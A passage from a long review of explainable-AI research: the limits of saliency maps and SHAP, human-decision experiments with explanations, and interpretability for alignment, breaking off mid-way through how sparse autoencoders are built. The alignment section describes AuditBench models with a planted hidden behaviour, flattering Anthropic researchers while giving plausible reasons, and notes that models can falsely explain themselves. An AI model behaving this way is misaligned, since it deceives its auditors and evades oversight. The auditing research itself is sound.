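In the last case, the researchers had noticed while watching the game that the heat map seemed to highlight enemies as they came close, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. The highlighting weakened slightly with distance for one of the five enemies, but when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the effect was close to zero for all five.

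Three claims about two games are a small sample, and Atrey and colleagues chose the claims themselves. They draw the suitably modest conclusion that saliency maps are good for suggesting ideas about an agent, which someone then has to test. A developer can do this with a simulator, but DARPA's test operator usually has no way to test an explanation read after a mission.

### An impossibility theorem

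The results so far concern particular methods on particular networks, so they might not apply to a better method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit for a whole class of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). The class includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is one of the most widely used methods for tables of data. SHAP replaces typical feature values with an input's actual values, one feature at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in the model's output, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be replaced. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

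That last property is called completeness. In symbols, the attributions φ for an input x satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where the baseline is the set of typical inputs, or a single blank one. The theorem's other condition on the method is linearity. If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the method must give each feature the attribution it would get on its own. Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to prefer SHAP and Integrated Gradients to simpler methods.

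Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income alone, measured in tens of thousands of dollars. One applicant has an income of 5, and the baseline is 0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be f(5) − f(0). The table shows four possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | Attribution | Effect of earning slightly more |
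|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Score falls |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | Score rises |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Score rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but more income helps the applicant under one and hurts her under the other. Models A, C and D are identical near her income, yet their attributions are positive, negative and zero. The attribution depends on how the model behaves at an income of 0, which is irrelevant to her question. The example also applies to larger models because, by linearity, adding terms for savings and age does not change the attributions for income.

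Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score. On seeing a 3, she answers "raise" with some probability t. She is then right about model A with probability t and right about model B with probability 1 − t. If p is her lowest chance of being right over all the models where the score rises, and q is her lowest chance over all those where it falls, then

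p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip scores exactly 1, and so does answering "raise" every time, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing. Their theorem extends the result to any question about how the model behaves near a given input, if the baseline includes something outside that neighbourhood and the possible models include ones built from straight pieces, as in the table. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

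The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may seldom behave like model B, so it does not imply that SHAP's users are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets, on subjects from credit approval to the age of shellfish, and on three image datasets. They tested how well SHAP and Integrated Gradients could show whether raising a feature would raise a network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

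The plain gradient and LIME, which are not in the theorem's class, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though no method did well on images. The image results are less damaging than they look, because the test was about single pixels and people don't read heat maps one pixel at a time. The tabular results matter more, because that is where people use SHAP for consequential decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, but Model D shows why that conclusion does not follow.

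Their remedy is to state the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, a developer changes the feature at random within the range of interest, runs the model each time, and looks for a change. This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect after n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For ten at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs. That is only a few times what RISE needs for one heat map, and the answer comes with a guarantee. But the developer has to think of the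 question first. Someone who suspects the road can paint it out, whereas a heat map might at least draw attention to a road that nobody had suspected.

### Methods that contradict each other

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another showed that it had weighed against refusal.

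Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients. How much the methods disagreed depended heavily on the data. On a classifier that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

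Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure the effects of different kinds of change, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with machine learning, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

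Agreement between explanation methods is not much better as evidence. LIME and SHAP probably agreed on photographs because both work by hiding the same patches, so they would share any error this causes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it pushes the model towards simpler behaviour that is easier to explain, but developers who train for agreement can no longer treat it as a sign that the explanations are right. Researchers have also shown that someone who wants to mislead can make some methods, including LIME and SHAP, produce false explanations.

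### Have attribution methods improved?

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the tests more visibly than the methods. Faithfulness is hard to test partly because it has no single measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score drops when the features with the highest attributions are removed, so a large drop is good. Another, sufficiency, is how far the score drops when only those features remain, so a small drop is good.

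The same explanation can score badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency. Suppose a classifier returns "truck" if it detects either a road or wheels, and the explanation for a photograph containing both names only the road. Removing the road doesn't change the output, because the wheels are still there, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. Keeping only the road doesn't change the output either, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency. A third measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. SHAP passes this test automatically because it satisfies that property, called completeness, which the impossibility theorem also relies on.

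*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results of tests based on altering a picture depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's score for its own answer or for the correct one. Sara Hooker and colleagues had earlier tried to get round the problem of unnatural, half-blank pictures by removing the supposedly important pixels and retraining the network on the altered pictures. In their test, several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels. But retraining produces a different network from the one being explained.

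Testers can avoid some of this by building models whose workings they already know, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for LIME in 2016. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a standard set of small tests of this kind, like those that programmers run on software. A method that fails on a simple model of known behaviour probably shouldn't be trusted on a complicated one. But passing these tests doesn't show that a method will work on a large trained network, which may behave in ways that nobody thought to include.

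*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) directly tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on 116 internal features of the kind that sparse autoencoders extract from a network. It compared each feature's attribution with the effect of changing that feature inside the network. The attributions were moderately good at predicting which features mattered, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.28, but they did not predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. The simpler of the study's two classifiers was a weighted sum, and its own weights predicted the direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41.

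This result is close to what one would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' work, though it involves a kind of model that the XAI teams never dealt with. A developer could reasonably use such scores to list features to examine, but would then have to change each feature to learn what it does.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can mislead someone who expects it to describe the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods assign importance to features with no statistical connection to what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and another measures only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so readings of 7 and 2 give 5. The second sensor alone carries no information about the signal, but the model depends on it, so a faithful method has to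 give it weight. A doctor who took that weight as evidence that the second measurement was a symptom would be wrong about the disease, even though the weight correctly describes the model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin had already gone further in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, urging people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. Her first argument doesn't depend on experiments. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation that is simpler than its model must therefore be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misrepresents it on the other 10%, and a defendant or patient can't tell which group they are in.

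A true explanation may also leave out nearly everything about how the model reached its output. In Rudin's example, saliency maps for a photograph of a husky highlight much the same parts of the dog for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "transverse flute". The maps don't tell a user how the network used those parts of the image.

Rudin called the trade-off that DARPA expected between accuracy and readability a myth for many problems, especially those where the data come as a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its workings are secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules on records from Florida. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within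 two years if any of these is true:

- he is male and aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it against their record in a minute and object if someone has entered the wrong number of offences, which is much harder with a secret formula. A court that used the three rules would also have no conflicting explanations to reconcile, unlike those Krishna and colleagues demonstrated with models including a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features.

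Rudin also gave a reason to expect such cases to be common. Data are usually noisy enough that many different models predict almost equally well, and in a large and varied set of good models, some are likely to be simple. This is a plausible reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. That seems right, and it would put the burden of proof on those who want to use a black box, which the XAI program did not do.

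The argument is much weaker for photographs and language. Readers know what the age column in a court record means, but the individual pixels of a photograph mean nothing to them. Someone or something has to turn those pixels into objects such as wheels and roads before a readable rule can apply, and no model that a person can read from end to end has done this as well as deep networks. Language is harder still, since nobody has come close to writing a readable set of rules that answers questions as well as a large language model.

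Rudin's reply for images was to make part of the network readable. One system she helped develop identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, so a user can see that it matched this wing with that one. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network built so that people can trace its answer to separate patches of the picture. Both approaches improve on using a separate program to write a plausible explanation. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar, or what each patch contributes, and that part is as hard to read as before. UCLA's and-or graphs had the same problem, since people could read the rules but not the features beneath them.

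So Rudin's criticism applies most strongly to lending, sentencing and much of medicine, where the data fit in a table. DARPA had chosen video analysis and simulated vehicles instead. In 2019, intelligence analysts searching drone footage had no interpretable model that worked as well as a neural network, and they still don't. They could only choose whether to use a network with a doubtful explanation or one without any.

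## Experiments on explanations and human decisions, 2019–2026

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still fail to improve its users' decisions. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments outside the XAI program that used readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. Because the models were readable, an unfaithful explanation cannot account for a poor result.

### A readable model and an overpriced apartment

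In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on estimating apartment prices with a model's help. Each model multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Participants had a model with either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some could see the multipliers, while others saw only the predicted price. The models' predictions were almost always identical, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

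People who could see the two-feature model predicted its output best. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

One apartment had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, far too much for a home of that size. People who could see the model's multipliers, including the one for bathrooms that caused this mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

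In the third experiment, all participants first estimated the prices without the model, and seeing the multipliers no longer did any harm. In the fourth, seeing them did harm again, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

The third experiment also measured how much weight people gave to the model's advice:

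weight = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction, and u₂ is the person's revised estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was not significantly different for the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

The participants were members of the public working on a single kind of problem, so the result may not hold for experts. The multipliers did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Like developers, the researchers had time and reason to look for faults, while the participants were trying to get through a list of apartments.

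### More acceptance, same score

Explanations can substantially change people's decisions without changing how many they get right. In a hypothetical example, an AI advises a user on 100 choices and gives correct advice on 80 of them. Each choice has only two options, so a user who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
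| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With the explanations, users follow 16 wrong recommendations instead of 12 and catch half as many of the AI's mistakes, but a researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the explanations had no effect. The change matters if the users' job is to catch mistakes, or if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

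If acceptance of right advice rises by a percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by b, the score changes by

0.8a − 0.2b

In the table, a is 5 and b is 20, so the two effects cancel out. If both rose by 10 points, the score would go up by 6, although users would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. An explanation that only makes people accept more advice will therefore look helpful when the AI is usually right. A user who accepted all the advice without reading it would also score 80.

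Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the studies reporting benefits from explanations had generally used an AI that was much more accurate than its users. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so leaving the decisions to it would have been more accurate.

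Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 people, using examples on which the AI was about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw explanations, in which LIME highlighted the most influential words, scored 88%.

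Showing explanations was not significantly better than showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. LIME's faults can't account for the result on the logic questions, because the researchers wrote those explanations themselves with the help of a test-preparation book. They also wrote supporting arguments for wrong answers, which may have made those answers unusually convincing.

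People may not notice that an explanation has failed to help. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose during the experiment. They would have done much better by always accepting the AI's answer, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

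### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. If so, better explanations will not help much unless something makes people read them.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right three-quarters of the time, suggested substitutes and explained each with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The table shows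 how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice and explanation after a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the designs that made them think. People with no AI still did far better on those questions, and the designs hardly changed the overall score. Since a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, the averages imply that the prompts to think lowered accuracy on the other questions from about 72% to 67%, as people also rejected some good advice.

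Buçinca and colleagues did not test advice without explanations, so they can't say how much of the over-reliance the explanations caused. They also found that participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose the design users preferred could easily pick the one that misled them most. Prompts to think improved performance on the whole task, including the choice of substitute, mainly for people who enjoy mental effort, so they may do less for a tired analyst.

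### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make the results comparable, it divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between people. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

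Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. However, they compared different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks and participants.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) better isolated the effect of explanations by using experiments that compared people given advice with explanations to people given advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people without them, where 50% would mean no benefit.

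Even this gain may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk ones, and the latter was not significantly different from zero. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and teaching by example. People given advice with explanations outperformed those given no help by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

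Results from studies of clinicians are just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six, and worsened it in two.

The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted results from 420 of them. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

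This result is more encouraging for explanations than the 2024 one, but it doesn't show that they help people judge advice. The comparison is with people who had no AI, and by the formula above, extra compliance with a good AI could produce the same gain. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Explanations written by language models

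Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, and developers can make it as persuasive as they want. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people's decisions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). The lead researcher works at the US Army Research Laboratory, so the military was still studying DARPA's original question.

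The 320 participants read short tables of facts about people and predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, which the researchers had prompted it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. Much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them follow the AI more, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

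| What participants saw | Share who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 23.8% |

The differences in this table are not statistically significant. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they did not show the newer explanations to participants. A better model would give better predictions, but it might also write more convincing arguments for its remaining mistakes.

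*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no sign that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. The explanations changed people's willingness to follow the AI by about the same amount whether its advice was right or wrong, which is enough to raise average appropriate reliance if the AI is usually right.

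Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) report a clearer benefit in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*. They asked 4,302 people without medical training to sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. These participants could check the AI's output against the text of the report, whereas those in the Army study could not look up whether the student had passed.

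### Why the program's results looked better

According to Turek's summary of the XAI program, explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. But a perfectly accurate explanation did harm in the case of the three-bathroom apartment, which was unusual and which the AI got wrong. Explanations also tended to do harm when the AI was wrong about beer reviews and logic questions. Nobody can say how large the conflict is without effect sizes from the program, but differences between the experiments could explain part of it.

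Task difficulty matters, as Turek noted, but so does whether users can recognise the AI's mistakes. Book reviews were an exception to Bansal and colleagues' main finding, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily judge the reviews that the AI misread, and the researchers think people learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. The 2024 meta-analysis found a similar pattern. The combination of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

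Training probably matters too. In the program's most successful study, an experimenter guided the StarCraft II players through the explanations. Bansal and colleagues' review task took people an average of 13 minutes, and the meal experiment took 15.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in the 74 papers covered by the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were correct. The table compares the performance of people who had both an AI and explanations with that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

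| | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Feedback alone also isn't enough to make explanations helpful. In studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned after every question whether they had been right, but explanations added nothing. Bansal's participants beat the AI when they had both explanations and feedback, but they did just as well without the explanations.

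The StarCraft players could also check CAMEL's explanations against the units they could see on the screen, whereas a heat map gives users nothing as specific to check.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report poor results from a user test of explanations in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour.

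| Explanation | Correct answers (25% by guessing) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

One agent's goal was to lose its life as quickly as possible, but people who saw its saliency maps most often answered that it was trying to eat dots. Participants' ratings of how well they understood each kind of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. They identified the agent's goal most accurately from the video, probably because it showed what the agent did and left them to draw their own conclusions, but they were still wrong almost half the time.

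### Answers that users can check

In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the beer review experiments, proposed a general account of these failures. They argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer.

For example, suppose an AI answers that 8,051 is not a prime number. The explanation "83 × 97" lets the user check the answer, because anyone can multiply the two numbers, although few people could have found them quickly. A heat map showing that the AI gave the most weight to the final digit might be faithful, but it would not help the user decide whether the answer was right.

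The same kind of explanation can help an analyst check one answer but not the opposite one. If the AI reports a truck half hidden under trees, it can draw a box around the spot for the analyst to inspect, but if it reports "no truck", it has nothing to mark and the analyst has to search the whole photograph. Misses are therefore harder to catch than false detections, and explanations of single answers are unlikely to change that.

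On this view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The box helps the analyst find the truck even if the classifier was responding to the road, but it teaches her nothing about how the classifier will behave on the next photograph. This may be acceptable for an analyst who checks every recommendation, but not for DARPA's test operator, who has no answer to check until the mission is over.

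### Evidence without a recommendation

Many decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or bail, can't be verified when someone has to make them. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should stop making and defending recommendations for decisions that call for judgement. In his approach, called evaluative AI, the user considers several hypotheses, the system provides evidence for and against each one, and the user then makes the decision.

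With the truck classifier, the analyst might ask for the evidence for and against "truck". A system that reported its evidence accurately would list the road as strong evidence for a truck and the wheels as weak evidence. She would see at once that something was wrong, without having to overcome the impression that the AI had already found the answer. The proposal also suits DARPA's intelligence analyst, who already has to weigh each item against a hypothesis.

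Some of the experiments support parts of this idea. Seeing the multipliers did no harm when people estimated apartment prices before seeing the model, and people caught more of the AI's mistakes about meals when they had to think first. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* likewise recommends having people form their own judgement before seeing an AI's output, and treating that output as a prompt to consider a hypothesis.

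Bansal and colleagues came close to testing Miller's proposal in a pilot study that highlighted the evidence for both possible answers. People were less likely to follow wrong advice than when the study highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, but their overall accuracy did not improve. It was not an entirely fair test, because people still saw the AI's recommended answer and its confidence in it.

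Weighing evidence also takes time, and an analyst with two hundred photographs may not have enough. Where an AI is much more accurate than its users, withholding its recommendation could easily make their decisions worse. The people who judged 51.1% of the hotel reviews correctly needed the AI's answer more than a balanced account of the evidence.

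## Interpretability for alignment and its debt to the program, 2017–2026

Miller's evaluative AI and the XAI program both depended on systems that would not mislead their users. Alignment researchers mostly study large language models, which can give a convincing explanation of their own behaviour even when it is false. These researchers want to know whether a model has aims or knowledge that its answers don't show, so they can't rely on asking it.

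### The auditor's question

DARPA's slides for bidders listed questions a system should answer for its user, including "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?" In an alignment audit, a developer or inspector instead searches a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 language models for practising such audits. Some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and behave normally with everyone else.

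An ordinary user would probably never notice the fault. The model would give a researcher praise and a stranger honest criticism, and it could give sensible reasons for either answer. The fault appears only when someone compares the two answers, which few people would think to do unless they already suspected something.

Auditors are usually experts with time to investigate and access to the model's internals, so they can use explanations that would be too technical or strange for DARPA's analyst. But they need those explanations to be faithful, and DARPA never listed faithfulness as a measure of success. An auditor who accepts a plausible but false explanation may approve a model that should not be released.

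### From naming units to editing facts

One line of this research descends directly from the program, although Bau and colleagues released the first version of Network Dissection, their method for naming units in image networks, a month before the program began. Zhou and colleagues credited an XAI contract in the longer version, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges the same contract. By then David Bau had moved from MIT to Northeastern University and was working on language models instead of image networks.

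The researchers wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token. The team's method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal states and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
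2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" and run it again, which usually lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one internal state restored to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability returns.

For an answer o and an internal state h, the effect is

P(o | noise, h restored) − P(o | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the model's feed-forward units, which work like those in any simple neural network, mattered much more than attention, which moves information between tokens.

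Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. They treated its weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value. To store a new value v for that key, the simplest version of their formula sets the new weights to

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. For a key at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the old memory is unchanged. The full method also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text. Bau and others had used the same idea in 2020 to edit a network that generates images, so the language-model work continued an earlier technique as well as an earlier contract.

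The team tested the method on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, and how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| | False answer preferred | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
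| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Single-layer edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

The researchers changed the network and got the result they predicted, but this leaves much unexplained. An edit works in only one direction, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the fact, but training may have put it somewhere else.

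The paper lists funding from the XAI program, another DARPA program called SAIL-ON, and an AI alignment grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

### The line that ran through Anthropic

The other line began with Chris Olah, who published *Zoom In* with five colleagues in 2020 while at OpenAI. They proposed explaining a network through its circuits, the connections that combine simple units into more complex ones. A unit that detects cars, for example, might draw on earlier units that detect wheels and windows. Olah then helped found Anthropic, where his group extended the approach to language models in 2021. Neither company was on any of the XAI program's teams.

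Sparse autoencoders are the tool most closely associated with interpretability research for alignment. An early paper on them, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, but not from any defence agency.

The two lines of research have since mixed. Meng and colleagues drew on the Anthropic group's 2021 account of how attention copies information. Samuel Marks, now at Anthropic, was lead author of a 2024 paper with Bau on circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, and led a 2025 audit of a model with a planted objective. Bau also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

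Alignment interpretability directly inherited only one research group from the program, along with the group's methods for finding and editing parts of a network and a contract that supported its move from images to language. Work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and alignment audits developed in parallel. Researchers in both lines label parts of a network and then change them to see what happens, but anyone trying to explain a network's internals would probably have thought of this approach.

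### How a sparse autoencoder works

Some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's group explained such units by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units. The network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across many units, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

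A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers build one as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations, x, at each token.
2. Convert x into a longer list of numbers, z = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c), with one number for each possible feature.
3. Rebuild the activations from that list as x̂ = W₂z + b.
4. Adjust W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.
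5. Collect the passages on which each feature is strongest, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

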